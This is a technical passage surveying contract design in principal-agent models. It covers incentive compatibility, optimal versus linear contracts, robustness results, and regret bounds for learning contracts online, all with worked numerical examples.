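- The agent can take one of n actions. Action i costs the agent c_i, and one action costs nothing.
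- There are m possible outcomes, and action i leads to outcome j with probability q_ij.
- Outcome j is worth r_j to the principal.
- A contract sets a payment w_j for each outcome j.

The principal sees the outcome but not the action. If the agent takes action i, the two sides expect to gain

agent: q_i1 w_1 + … + q_im w_m − c_i

principal: q_i1 (r_1 − w_1) + … + q_im (r_m − w_m).

Three conditions limit what the principal can do. *Incentive compatibility* means that the agent takes the action that gives it the highest expected payoff under the contract. *Participation* means that this payoff is at least zero, since the agent would otherwise refuse the contract. *Limited liability* means that no payment is below zero, so the principal cannot fine the agent for a bad result. If the agent has an action that takes no effort, incentive compatibility and limited liability together guarantee participation.

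If two actions are equally good for the agent, the model assumes the agent takes the one the principal prefers. The principal could normally make that action strictly better for the agent by paying slightly more.

### A posted price as a contract

A posted price is the special case of a contract that pays for results in which the agent can only accept or refuse. In procurement, a worker who accepts always finishes the task, at a cost c that the employer does not know, and a worker who refuses always produces nothing. The contract is a single payment p for finishing the task, and the worker accepts if p is at least c. Ho and colleagues treat refusal as an effort level with no cost and no pay.

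Selling also fits this model. Suppose no buyer values the good at more than 1, and treat a price p as a discount of 1 − p from a full price of 1. A buyer with value v would lose 1 − v by paying the full price, so the buyer accepts if the discount covers that loss, which means v is at least p. If the buyer accepts, the seller keeps p.

### Three levels of effort

The survey's main example has three actions, here called no effort, medium effort and high effort, and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

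| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to the agent | Expected reward | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| High effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

A principal who could see the effort would pay 2 for high effort and keep 4. But an outcome of 1 can follow from either medium or high effort, so the principal has to make high effort worthwhile for the agent through payments that depend only on the outcome.

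Finding the cheapest way to do that is a linear program. Write w_0, w_1 and w_7 for the payments after each outcome. To induce high effort, the principal has to

minimise w_1/6 + 5w_7/6

subject to

w_1/6 + 5w_7/6 − 2 ≥ w_1/2 + w_7/2 − 1 (high effort is at least as good as medium)

w_1/6 + 5w_7/6 − 2 ≥ w_0 (high effort is at least as good as none)

and no payment below zero. The first constraint simplifies to w_7 ≥ w_1 + 3. The cheapest solution is therefore to pay 3 for an outcome of 7 and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 2.5, which leaves the principal 3.5.

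The principal solves one such program for each action and compares the profits. Inducing medium effort requires an expected payment of 1 and gives the principal a profit of 3, while inducing no effort gives a profit of 0. The best contract therefore induces high effort and gives a profit of 3.5.

The agent gets 0.5 more than the cost of the effort because of limited liability. If the principal could charge the agent a fee, it could sell the whole job for 4 and let the agent keep the reward. The agent would then choose high effort and break even. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen point out in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) that this solution doesn't fit most real jobs, since salespeople, for example, don't usually buy the company they work for.

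Some actions are never an agent's best choice, whatever the payments for results. Suppose no effort costs nothing and always fails, medium effort costs 1.2 and succeeds half the time, and high effort costs 2 and always succeeds. Tossing a coin between no effort and high effort also succeeds half the time, at an average cost of only 1. So under any payments, at least one of those two is better for the agent than medium effort.

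### Why the best contract is hard to explain and easy to break

The best contract in the example pays only for the outcome of 7 because that outcome is the best evidence of high effort. It is 5/3 times as likely under high effort as under medium effort, while an outcome of 1 is only a third as likely. A contract designed as a test of effort can look strange as a pay scheme. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give an example with four actions, costing 0, 1, 2 and 2.2, and these six outcomes:

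| Worth to the principal | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 |

The agent gets nothing for the best outcome, 5.2. The principal wants the third action, because the fourth costs the agent 0.2 more and adds only 0.1 to the expected reward. Only the fourth action can produce 5.2, so paying for that outcome would encourage the agent to choose the fourth action. A salesperson on this contract who had sold 5.2 could earn more by cancelling an order.

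Finding the best contract also requires knowing the costs and probabilities exactly. In the three-action example, a payment of 3 makes the agent indifferent between medium and high effort, so a small change in a cost or probability can change which one the agent chooses.

| Payments for 0, 1 and 7 | Agent's effort | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3 | High | 3.50 |
| 0, 0, 3.06 | High | 3.45 |
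| 0, 0, 2.94 | Medium | 2.53 |
| 0, 0.06, 3 | Medium | 2.47 |

The last row shows that even a more generous contract can fail. Its small payment for an outcome of 1 makes medium effort more attractive to the agent, and the principal loses over a quarter of the profit. The same happens if the payments are right but high effort costs the agent 2.01 instead of 2, which cuts the profit to 2.5.

*Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers agents who may take any action whose payoff to them is within δ of the best, and assumes they pick the one that is worst for the principal. The principal can protect itself by moving the payment for each outcome part of the way towards its own reward for that outcome. Moving a tenth of the way changes the payments from 0, 0 and 3 to 0, 0.1 and 3.4. The principal's profit falls by a tenth, to 3.15, but high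 effort is now better for the agent by 0.10.

This works because the agent now bears a share s of any profit the principal loses. An agent who gives up less than δ can therefore reduce the profit by less than δ/s, measured under the original contract. If all rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best profit from a perfectly responding agent is OPT, choosing s = √δ guarantees a profit of at least

OPT − 2√δ + δ.

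For δ = 0.01, this is OPT − 0.19, so guarding against small mistakes can substantially reduce the principal's payoff. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that for some problems with many actions, no contract does noticeably better.

In the example, the principal could get the same margin more cheaply by raising only the payment for 7, to 3.3, which leaves a profit of 3.25. But the principal would then need to know which outcome is the best evidence of high effort, which isn't necessary when moving all the payments towards the rewards.

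### Paying a fixed share

A *linear contract* pays the agent a fixed share β of the reward, as in commissions and sharecropping. An agent who takes an action with expected reward R and cost c then has an expected payoff of βR − c, so the probabilities of individual outcomes affect this payoff only through R.

In the three-action example, medium effort gives the agent 4β − 1 and high effort gives 6β − 2. The agent makes no effort if the share β is below 1/4, medium effort if it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and high effort if it is at least 1/2. The principal keeps (1 − β)R.

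| Share | Agent's effort | Expected reward | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Medium | 4 | 3.00 |
| 0.26 | Medium | 4 | 2.96 |
| 0.49 | Medium | 4 | 2.04 |
| 0.50 | High | 6 | 3.00 |
| 0.51 | High | 6 | 2.94 |

The best linear contract earns 3, with a share of either 25% or 50%, while the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. A principal who aims for 50% loses 0.06 by paying 51% and 0.96, or 16 times as much, by paying 49%.

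This jump is the main difficulty that contracts add to learning. A seller facing a smooth demand curve loses little by posting a price near the best one, and can use results at nearby prices to find it. Here, a principal who repeatedly offers 49% learns that it earns 2.04, but cannot tell from those results that offering 50% would raise the profit by almost half.

With a linear contract, the principal knows that it is safer to set the share too high than too low. A larger share gives the reward more weight relative to the agent's cost, so the agent never switches to an action with a lower expected reward. Exceeding the best share by ε therefore lowers the principal's expected profit by at most ε times the expected reward at the best share. Paying more is not always safe when the principal sets a separate payment for each outcome, as the extra 0.06 for an outcome of 1 showed. Moving the payments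 towards the rewards is still fairly safe, but most other directions are not. The number of rounds needed to learn a good contract depends heavily on this difference.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Linear contracts are common in practice, although they are rarely optimal in the standard model. Economists have long suspected that people use them because they are robust, and Carroll (2015) makes this idea precise in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*. In his model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may have any number of others. The principal judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could lead to. Carroll proves that a linear contract is best by this measure.

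Suppose the agent gets a third of the reward and can expect a payoff of 400 from an action the principal knows about. The agent will switch to an action the principal doesn't know about only if its expected payoff is at least as high. The payoff is the payment minus the cost of effort, so the expected payment is always at least 400. The principal keeps twice what the agent gets, and is therefore guaranteed at least 800 in expectation.

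A share β guarantees (1 − β)/β times the agent's best payoff from the known actions. For a known action with expected reward R and cost c, the best share is √(c/R), which guarantees (√R − √c)². In the three-action example, high effort gives the best guarantee, with a share of √(2/6), or about 58%.

| Contract | Profit if the agent has only the three known actions | Profit guaranteed whatever else the agent can do |
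|---|---|---|
| 3 for an outcome of 7 | 3.50 | 0.67 |
| 25% share | 3.00 | 0 |
| 50% share | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 58% share | 2.54 | 1.07 |

The first row shows why Carroll's theorem holds. Under that contract, the agent can count on a payoff of 0.5. The worst unknown action costs nothing and produces 7 one time in six and otherwise 0. It pays the agent 0.5 on average and leaves the principal 4/6. A straight line through the payments for 0 and 7 is a linear contract with a share of 3/7, and it pays the agent at least as much as the original contract for every outcome. The agent's payoff from the known actions rises to 0.71, and the principal keeps 4/3 of whatever the agent is paid, so the principal's guarantee rises to 0.95.

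For any other contract, Carroll draws a line that touches the payments at the worst case and never falls below them. If the line includes a fixed sum paid for every outcome, the principal can drop that sum, because it does not affect the agent's choice.

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen show that linear contracts are also best in the worst case when the principal knows the cost and expected reward of every action, but not how likely each outcome is. The expected payment under a linear contract depends only on the expected reward, while other contracts may do badly if the probabilities differ from those the principal assumed. Suppose that medium and high effort still have expected rewards of 4 and 6, but the outcome is always either 0 or 7. Paying 3 for an outcome of 7 now induces only medium effort, and the profit falls from 3.5 to 2.29. Giving the agent 50% of the reward still earns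 the principal 3.

*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends this result to agents who divide their effort among several tasks and are paid a separate rate for each measured result. It also considers teams whose members do not know the probabilities either. If any member of such a team is paid something other than a fixed sum plus a fixed rate, the only outcome that remains stable whatever the probabilities are is that nobody makes an effort.

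### Limits of the case for linear contracts

Carroll acknowledges that his worst case, an agent who can produce a mediocre result without effort, is often unrealistic. He shows that a linear contract remains best if the principal also knows a lower bound on the effort needed for each level of expected output. But the model does not suit jobs where the agent could gain a lot from harming the principal, for example by stealing the output, because there may then be no contract that guarantees a profit. Carroll suggests that employers may settle for contracts that do reasonably well under a rough picture of the job, and does not claim that they consciously plan for the worst case.

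The theorem also assumes that the principal picks one contract. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the principal can guarantee more by drawing the share at random, because no single unknown action is the worst for every share. In some cases, the gain is arbitrarily large. The agent sees the share before choosing an action, and every contract in the best lottery is still linear. Randomising helps only if the agent's unknown options do not depend on the draw.

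Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that when the principal knows the agent's n possible actions, the best contract of any kind earns at most n times as much as the best linear one. Their proof uses the shares at which the agent switches from one action to the next. At such a share, the agent gains nothing from switching, so the principal receives the whole increase in reward minus cost. No single increase can therefore exceed the best linear profit. In the three-action example, the two increases are 3 and 1, the best linear profit is 3, and no contract can earn more than 3 + 1 = 4.

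The factor n is the exact worst case. The table gives a version of their construction in which each action leads to a known reward.

| Reward | Cost | Share needed | Profit from that share | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 0.99 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 996.3 | 0.999 | 1 | 3.7 |

Every linear contract earns the principal at most 1, but paying 996.3 for a reward of 1,000 and nothing otherwise earns 3.7. This example needs rewards that differ by a factor of 1,000, and large losses from linear contracts typically need widely spread rewards. The loss is also bounded by a multiple of the logarithm of the spread in expected rewards, and a similar bound holds for the spread in costs. It can therefore be very large only if there are many actions and both spreads are wide.

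However, moderate losses are common in simpler cases. In the six-outcome example, the best linear contract pays nothing and earns 2.01 instead of 2.95, because a share large enough to induce any costly action is too expensive. A linear contract has to pay for reward the agent would have produced for free, while other contracts can pay only for the improvement.

The loss can be larger when the agent's type is hidden. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) shows that the worst-case factor grows in proportion to the number of types. But *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that linear contracts are close to optimal when there is enough uncertainty about the type. The bad cases therefore seem to come from particular sets of types rather than from uncertainty itself.

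The principal also benefits when agents will accept slightly less than their best payoff. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) shows that if the agent will take a recommended action that is within δ of the best, some linear contract earns the principal a fixed fraction, depending only on δ, of the highest possible reward minus cost. These agents use their leeway in the principal's favour, unlike the agents of Bacchiocchi and colleagues.

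### Learning a share is learning a demand curve

With only two outcomes, choosing a share is the same problem as choosing a price. Zuo (2024) proves this in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* for a task worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent chooses the probability of success a, at a cost c(a) that rises at an increasing rate. The best contract in this setting is linear, so considering only linear contracts does not rule it out.

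1. A share β pays the agent β for a success, so the agent's expected payoff is βa − c(a).
2. The agent raises a until the cost of a little more success equals the payment for it, which is where c′(a) = β.
3. The principal keeps p = 1 − β of each success. Write D(p) for the success probability that the agent chooses when the principal keeps p. It falls as p rises, because the agent's share shrinks.
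4. The principal sees a success with probability D(p) and earns p·D(p) per round on average.

A seller who posts a price p to buyers with demand curve D makes a sale with probability D(p) and earns p·D(p) on average. A principal who chooses what share of the result to keep gets exactly the same kind of feedback, so any pricing algorithm can choose that share with the same regret.

Suppose the cost is c(a) = a²/2. Then c′(a) = a, so the agent chooses a = β, and D(p) = 1 − p, which is the demand curve of buyers whose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

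| Agent's share | Principal keeps | Success probability | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The profits are the same as for prices of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 in the first section.

The argument also works in reverse. Take a continuous demand curve that falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the price rises from 0 to 1, and let v(x) be the price at which a fraction x of buyers accept. If an agent's marginal cost of raising the success probability is 1 − v(x) at probability x, the agent responds exactly as those buyers do. Each extra percentage point of success corresponds to one buyer in a hundred, and the agent supplies it if the share covers its cost, just as the buyer buys if the value covers the price. Results about learning demand curves therefore apply here, including the √T lower bound and the upper bound that matches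 it, up to logarithms, when revenue has a single smooth peak.

The comparison also explains the jump in the three-action example. The principal's profit there equals that of a seller with six customers, four who value the good at 0.75 and two who value it at 0.5. A price of 0.5 sells to all six and earns 3, while a price of 0.51 loses two of them and earns 2.04. Only the profits match, because the principal sees rewards of 0, 1 or 7 instead of a yes or no. A contract with a separate payment for each of several outcomes has no such counterpart in the pricing of a single good, because the principal must choose several numbers instead of one.

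## How many rounds it takes to learn a good contract

When a principal sets a separate payment for each outcome, the number of possible contracts grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If every payment must be a multiple of 0.1 between 0 and 1, there are 121 possible contracts for two outcomes and 161,051 for five. A finer grid of payments takes longer to test, but a coarse one may contain no good contract, because a tiny change in one payment can make the agent switch to a lower level of effort. Researchers first studied the problem in 2014 but did not determine how fast regret must grow, up to logarithmic factors, until 2026.

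In the standard setting, rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1, a new myopic agent arrives each round, and the principal sees only the outcome. The benchmark is the best single contract for the whole population of agents.

*Learning Optimal Contracts* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves that when payments have no upper limit, no number of rounds is enough to guarantee a nearly optimal contract, because the payment that works may be larger than any the principal has tried. Suppose that careless work is good half the time, while careful work costs the worker 0.1 and is good three times in four. One careful job in a hundred also brings a letter of thanks from a customer, which careless work never does. Good work is worth 1 to the principal. Paying 10 for a letter and nothing otherwise makes care worthwhile at an average cost of 0.1, so the principal earns 0.65. If no payment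 can exceed 1, the principal does best to pay nothing and earn 0.5. If only one careful job in 10,000 brought a letter, the payment for a letter would have to be 1,000.

### Refining the grid as results come in

Ho and colleagues describe a contract by its increments, meaning how much more each outcome pays than the next worse one. Their method starts with a single cell that contains every contract and splits cells as it goes, rather than using a fixed grid.

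1. Score each cell by its average profit so far, plus an estimate of how much profit varies inside the cell, plus a bonus for having few trials.
2. Take the cell with the highest score and post, at random, either the contract with the smallest increments in the cell or the one with the largest.
3. When the error due to chance has become small compared with the estimated variation, split the cell in half along every dimension.

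The estimate of variation, called the *virtual width*, assumes first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for any two levels of effort, one is at least as likely as the other to reach or exceed each quality level. Under this assumption, larger increments never lower the expected reward V or the expected payment P. If V₊ and P₊ are the values for the contract with the largest increments in the cell, and V₋ and P₋ are those for the contract with the smallest, then every contract in the cell earns between V₋ − P₊ and V₊ − P₋. The virtual width is the difference between these two limits.

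Suppose a contract pays b for any finished task and a bonus p for good work, which is worth 1 to the principal. If the chance of good work is p, the principal earns p(1 − p) − b per finished task on average.

| Cell | V₊ − P₋ | V₋ − P₊ | Virtual width | True variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p from 0.4 to 0.6, b from 0 to 0.2 | 0.44 | −0.16 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| p from 0.5 to 0.6, b from 0 to 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

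The virtual width is too high in both cells, but it roughly halves when the cell's size is halved. If a cell contains a jump in effort, a gap remains between V₊ and V₋ however small the cell is, so the method keeps splitting promising cells around the jump.

Regret depends on how many cells the method has to examine, counted as those that contain a contract within ε of the best and have a virtual width of at least about ε. The *width dimension* is the smallest d for which this number grows no faster than ε^(−d) as ε shrinks, and regret is of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), times a logarithm. In the example, a contract is within ε of the best only if b is at most about ε and p is within about √ε of its best value. That leaves about √ε/ε = ε^(−1/2) cells, so d is 1/2 and regret is of order T^(3/5), or about 4,000 for a million rounds. A fixed grid with spacing ψ has about 1/ψ² contracts. Testing them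 adds about √T/ψ to regret and rounding to the grid adds ψT, so the best spacing gives regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 for a million rounds.

The method improves on a fixed grid in easy cases but not in the worst case, and the principal cannot know the width dimension beforehand. Ho and colleagues also had no general upper bound on the loss from rounding payments, and no lower bound to show how much better another method could be.

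### A safe direction for rounding

Zhu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design*, limit the rounding loss without assuming stochastic dominance. They move every payment a fraction α of the way towards the principal's own reward, the same adjustment that protects a principal against agents who make small mistakes. They prove that the principal loses at most about 2α from this adjustment. If each payment is also off by up to r, the loss grows by about 2r/α.

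The contracts that can safely replace a given contract therefore form a narrow cone that starts at that contract and points towards the rewards. To keep the loss of order ε, the principal sets α = ε, which limits r to order ε². The grid can have steps of ε towards the rewards but needs steps of ε² in the other m − 1 directions, so it has about (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts. Running UCB on this grid gives regret of order T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)). For a million rounds, that is about 63,000 with two outcomes and 285,000 with five.

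### The best possible rate

Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* that the minimax rate is T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of outcomes, including "nothing happened". The result allows any mixture of agent types and any set of actions, even an infinite one. The main restriction is that an agent who is indifferent between actions must choose by a rule that does not change over time.

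*Only payment differences matter.* Adding 0.1 to every payment gives the agent 0.1 more whatever it does, so it has no reason to act differently, and the principal loses 0.1. The principal can therefore set the lowest payment to zero and describe a contract by how much more or less each outcome pays than one reference outcome. With m outcomes, this leaves m − 1 numbers to learn. An indifferent agent might still switch actions when all payments shift by the same amount, so the proof moves the payments very slightly towards the principal's rewards to keep the switch from noticeably reducing the principal's profit.

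*Best responses are monotone.* For any two contracts, if we multiply the change in each outcome's payment by the change in its probability and add up the results, the total is never negative. This is because, under each contract, the agent weakly prefers the action it chooses to the one it would choose under the other, and adding these two inequalities cancels the costs of the actions. In particular, if the principal raises only the payment for success, the probability of success can jump up but cannot fall.

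*A change of coordinates removes the jumps.* Suppose the agent either succeeds or fails, and success is worth 1. The agent succeeds with probability 0.2 without effort and 0.8 with effort, which costs the agent 0.3. The agent makes the effort if the bonus x for success is at least 0.5. Let Q(x) be the resulting success probability, and let z = x + Q(x).

| Bonus x | Success probability Q(x) | z | Profit |
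|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.104 |
| 0.49 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.102 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.30 | 0.400 |
| 0.51 | 0.8 | 1.31 | 0.392 |

Bonuses of 0.49 and 0.50 are close together but earn very different profits, and their values of z are far apart. Q never falls as x rises, so if the z values of two contracts differ by 0.01, their bonuses and success probabilities each differ by at most 0.01, and their profits are close too. With more outcomes, x and Q(x) are lists of m − 1 numbers, and the same inequality ensures that contracts with similar z earn similar profits.

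*A UCB rule chooses among simulators.* The principal cannot calculate z for a contract because it does not know Q, but it can search for the contract that has a given z. Ai and colleagues call each such search a simulator, although it makes real offers to real agents. With two outcomes, it works like this:

1. Start with a bonus of 0.
2. On the n-th offer, post the current bonus x_n, and let X be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise.
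3. Change the bonus to x_n − (x_n + X − z)/(n + 1), keeping it within the allowed range, and go back to step 2.

On average X equals Q(x_n), so the bonus tends to rise when x + Q(x) is below the target and fall when it is above. If every X equaled its average, the bonuses for a target of 1.3 would be 0, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.525, and they would keep falling towards 0.5, the best bonus. Random variation sometimes pushes the bonus below 0.5, but x + Q(x) is then about 0.6 below the target, so the next corrections are large. Over n offers, the average loss compared with the contract the simulator is approaching is at most of order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

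The principal sets up one simulator for each point on a grid of z values with spacing ε. It treats the simulators as arms and always continues the one with the highest average profit plus bonus, while the others pause. Some grid points, such as z = 1 in the example, match no contract, and the UCB rule gradually abandons their simulators if they earn less. There are about ε^(−(m−1)) simulators, so the regret is about

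Tε + √(T × ε^(−(m−1))).

The two terms are equal when ε = T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives T^(m/(m+1)).

The table compares this rate with the earlier upper bound over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The principal could earn at most 1,000,000 over those rounds. The last column shows how many rounds it takes to reduce the average loss to 0.01 at the new rate.

| Outcomes m | Minimax rate | Regret at T = 1,000,000 | Upper bound of Zhu and colleagues | Rounds for an average loss of 0.01 |
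|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 63,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 31,600 | 139,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 285,000 | 1 trillion |

A platform that pays by five-star rating, rather than by whether the customer was satisfied, may be able to design a better contract, but in the worst case its regret from learning is ten times as high. These figures show how the difficulty grows and are not guarantees. With two outcomes and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor in the proof is above 100,000, so the proven bound on regret is far higher than the principal could possibly earn.

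For the lower bound, Ai and colleagues construct an agent from whom the principal can earn at most 1/2 per round. They then lower the cost of one of the agent's actions by an amount of order ε², which raises profit by an amount of order ε in one small region of contracts. This region could be in about ε^(−(m−1)) places. The principal learns nothing about the region from offers outside it and needs about 1/ε² offers inside it to detect the change, so finding the region takes about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds. A principal with fewer rounds than that will probably miss the region and lose about εT. All the agents in this construction are identical, so the slow rate does not come from a varied population.

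### A lower bound that cannot be right

Zhu and colleagues also state a lower bound of order T^(1 − 1/(m+2)), where m is the total number of outcomes. Dütting and colleagues repeat it in their 2026 survey and conclude that regret for general contracts must be essentially linear in T. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* quotes a higher lower bound, T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), which is the rate of Zhu and colleagues' upper bound.

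None of these bounds can hold if m is the total number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the stated lower bound on regret is T^(3/4), but the algorithm of Ai and colleagues has regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these rates give about 31,600 and 10,000. Logarithmic factors cannot close this gap for large T.

Ai and colleagues trace the conflict to two problems in the proof. One is that the theorem counts all outcomes, while the proof uses m outcomes plus "nothing happened", or m + 1 in total. With the correct count, the bound becomes T^(m/(m+1)), the new minimax rate.

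The other problem is a gap in the proof when there are more than two outcomes. The proof lowers the cost of one action by a small amount Δ and assumes that the agent then takes this action everywhere in a box-shaped set of contracts. But at one corner of the box, the action is worse than its rivals by Δ for each outcome other than "nothing happened". With five outcomes, the losses add up to 4Δ and the lower cost offsets only Δ of that, so the agent prefers another action by 3Δ. With two outcomes, the lower cost exactly offsets the single loss, so the proof works. Ai and colleagues repair the argument by replacing the box with the set of contracts where the losses add up to at most Δ.

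The correction leaves the main conclusion of Zhu and colleagues in place: the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

### Learning a share

A principal who uses only linear contracts avoids this growth. Regret is then measured against the best fixed share of the reward. Paying a share slightly above the best one costs the principal at most the difference between the two per round, so a grid with spacing ε always includes a share that loses at most ε per round, or εT over T rounds. Testing the 1/ε shares with UCB adds about √(T/ε), and the total is smallest at about ε = T^(−1/3). Zhu and colleagues prove that the regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, however many outcomes and actions there are, and that no algorithm can guarantee a lower order. For a million rounds, that means about 100 shares and a regret of about 10,000.

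As the previous section showed, learning a share is faster when the outcome is either success or failure and profit has a single smooth peak, with regret of order √(T log T). Zuo notes that this does not conflict with the T^(2/3) lower bound, which uses an agent with a huge number of actions, a case the smoothness assumption rules out. Learning can also be fast without smoothness if there are few types of agent and few actions. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* cites an algorithm with regret of order √(ndT) for d types of agent with n actions each, as long as n is below T^(1/3). With two types and three actions, √(ndT) is about 2,450 over a million rounds.

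Whether a principal should settle for a linear contract depends on how long it will be hiring. In the three-action example from the previous section, the best linear contract earned 3 and the best contract of any kind earned 3.5. If we divide all amounts by 7 so that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference is 0.071 per round.

| Rounds | Learning a share, plus the shortfall of the best share | Learning separate payments for three outcomes |
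|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 71 = 171 | 178 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 71,400 = 81,400 | 31,600 |

By these figures, separate payments become the better choice after about 2,000 rounds. The true number is probably much higher, because the table leaves out the large logarithmic factor in the bound for general contracts.

### Assumptions that make learning faster

*Few actions.* If all agents are identical and can take only n different actions, the contracts divide into at most n regions with flat boundaries, one for each action. Bacchiocchi and colleagues find these regions approximately. The principal cannot see the action, so it posts the same contract many times and compares the frequencies of the outcomes with those it has recorded before. If they match one recorded action, it assumes the agent took that action. If they match none, it adds a new action, and if they match several, it merges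 those. After adding or merging, it starts mapping the regions again, which happens at most 2n times. To find a boundary, the principal repeatedly halves the line between two contracts that lead to different actions. It then solves a linear program in each region and moves the payments in the best contract slightly towards its own reward for each outcome, so that small errors in the boundaries have little effect.

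The regret is of order m^n × T^(4/5), times a polynomial in m and n. This is polynomial in the number of outcomes m when the number of actions n is fixed, which answered a question that Zhu and colleagues had left open. But with five outcomes and three actions, m^n is 125, and the bound for a million rounds is about 8 million even without the polynomial factor, which is more than the principal could earn. The power of T is lower than in the general rate only when there are more than four outcomes.

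*Diminishing returns.* Zuo assumes that identical agents choose how much effort to make, that effort becomes steadily more costly, and that extra effort adds less and less to the expected reward. The principal can then learn everything it needs from linear contracts. It posts a range of shares, many times each, and records the outcomes. Suppose a share of 0.3 leads to an expected reward of 0.40 and a share of 0.4 leads to 0.50. The agent was willing to produce the extra 0.10 for a share of 0.4 but not for 0.3, so the extra effort must cost it between 0.03 and 0.04. Adding up such steps gives the cost of each level of effort. The principal now approximately knows all the numbers in the standard model, and can solve the linear programs for the best contract whose payments never fall as outcomes improve.

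Getting within ε of that contract takes about 1/ε⁶ rounds, regardless of the number of outcomes. For ε = 0.01 that is about a trillion rounds, as many as the general method needs for five outcomes, so the assumption saves rounds only when there are more than five. The principal may also have to test shares above 100% and lose money on them.

Chen, Chen, Deng and Huang proved a similar result in 2024 for agents with a finite set of actions, assuming stochastic dominance as well as diminishing returns. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* gives the regret of their method as order m^(11/21) × T^(20/21) for m outcomes and T rounds. With five outcomes and a million rounds, this exceeds the number of rounds. Zuo's approach needs fewer rounds, but its regret is measured only against contracts whose payments rise with the outcome.

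*Smooth monotone contracts.* Cohen, Deligkas and Koren (2022) restrict the contracts as well as the agents' abilities. When the outcome improves, the payment may not fall, and it may not rise by more than the principal's reward does, so neither side loses from a better outcome. This rules out contracts like the six-outcome one in the previous section, which paid 0.15 for a result worth 4.9 and 3.93 for a result worth 5. This restriction and stochastic dominance let them bound the rounding loss even for agents who dislike risk, but they still need a number of rounds exponential in m. Zhu and colleagues obtain a rate of T^(1 − 1/(m+2)) under stochastic dominance and a restriction on contracts, but Ai and colleagues have since proved a lower rate for risk-neutral agents without either assumption.

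*Smooth responses.* Zuo gives a condition that removes the jumps when agents are of different types. The cost of effort must curve upwards more strongly than the probability of reaching any given outcome or better. A small change in the contract then changes each agent's effort only slightly, so the principal can use standard algorithms for smooth functions. Their regret is of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)), where z measures how many contracts are nearly as good as the best one.

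*Two actions.* The 2026 paper on binary actions considers agents who either work or shirk and differ only in their cost of working. The principal knows how likely each outcome is after work and after shirking. Under any contract, agents whose cost is below some threshold work and the others shirk. A linear program finds the cheapest contract for each threshold, so the principal only has to learn the best threshold, even if there are hundreds of outcomes. Because the cost of the cheapest contract can change sharply with the threshold, the grid of thresholds must be unevenly spaced.

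The regret is of order T^(2/3) even if an adversary chooses the agents' costs, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower order. If every agent has the same unknown cost, the principal can narrow it down by testing thresholds and then use a contract that leaves some margin for error. The regret is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The paper compares its result with an algorithm for agents who have more actions but whose types are also single numbers. That algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4) times a polynomial in the numbers of actions and outcomes, and assumes that no narrow range of costs contains a large share of the agents.

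### Menus of contracts

A principal can also offer several contracts and let the agent pick one. The principal then learns from the agent's choice as well as from the outcome. Suppose a worker succeeds half the time with effort and never without it, and the effort costs c, which the principal does not know. The principal offers a choice between a fixed payment of 0.1 and a payment of 0.4 for success.

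A worker who takes the fixed payment has no reason to make an effort and gains 0.1. One who takes the payment for success and works gains 0.2 − c on average. The worker therefore picks the payment for success if c is below 0.1 and the fixed payment if c is above 0.1, so the principal learns from a single choice which side of 0.1 c is on. If the principal offered only a payment of 0.2 for success, workers with c below 0.1 would again make the effort, but half of them would fail, and the principal could not tell from a failure whether the worker had tried. With more levels of effort, a longer menu can sort workers into more groups.

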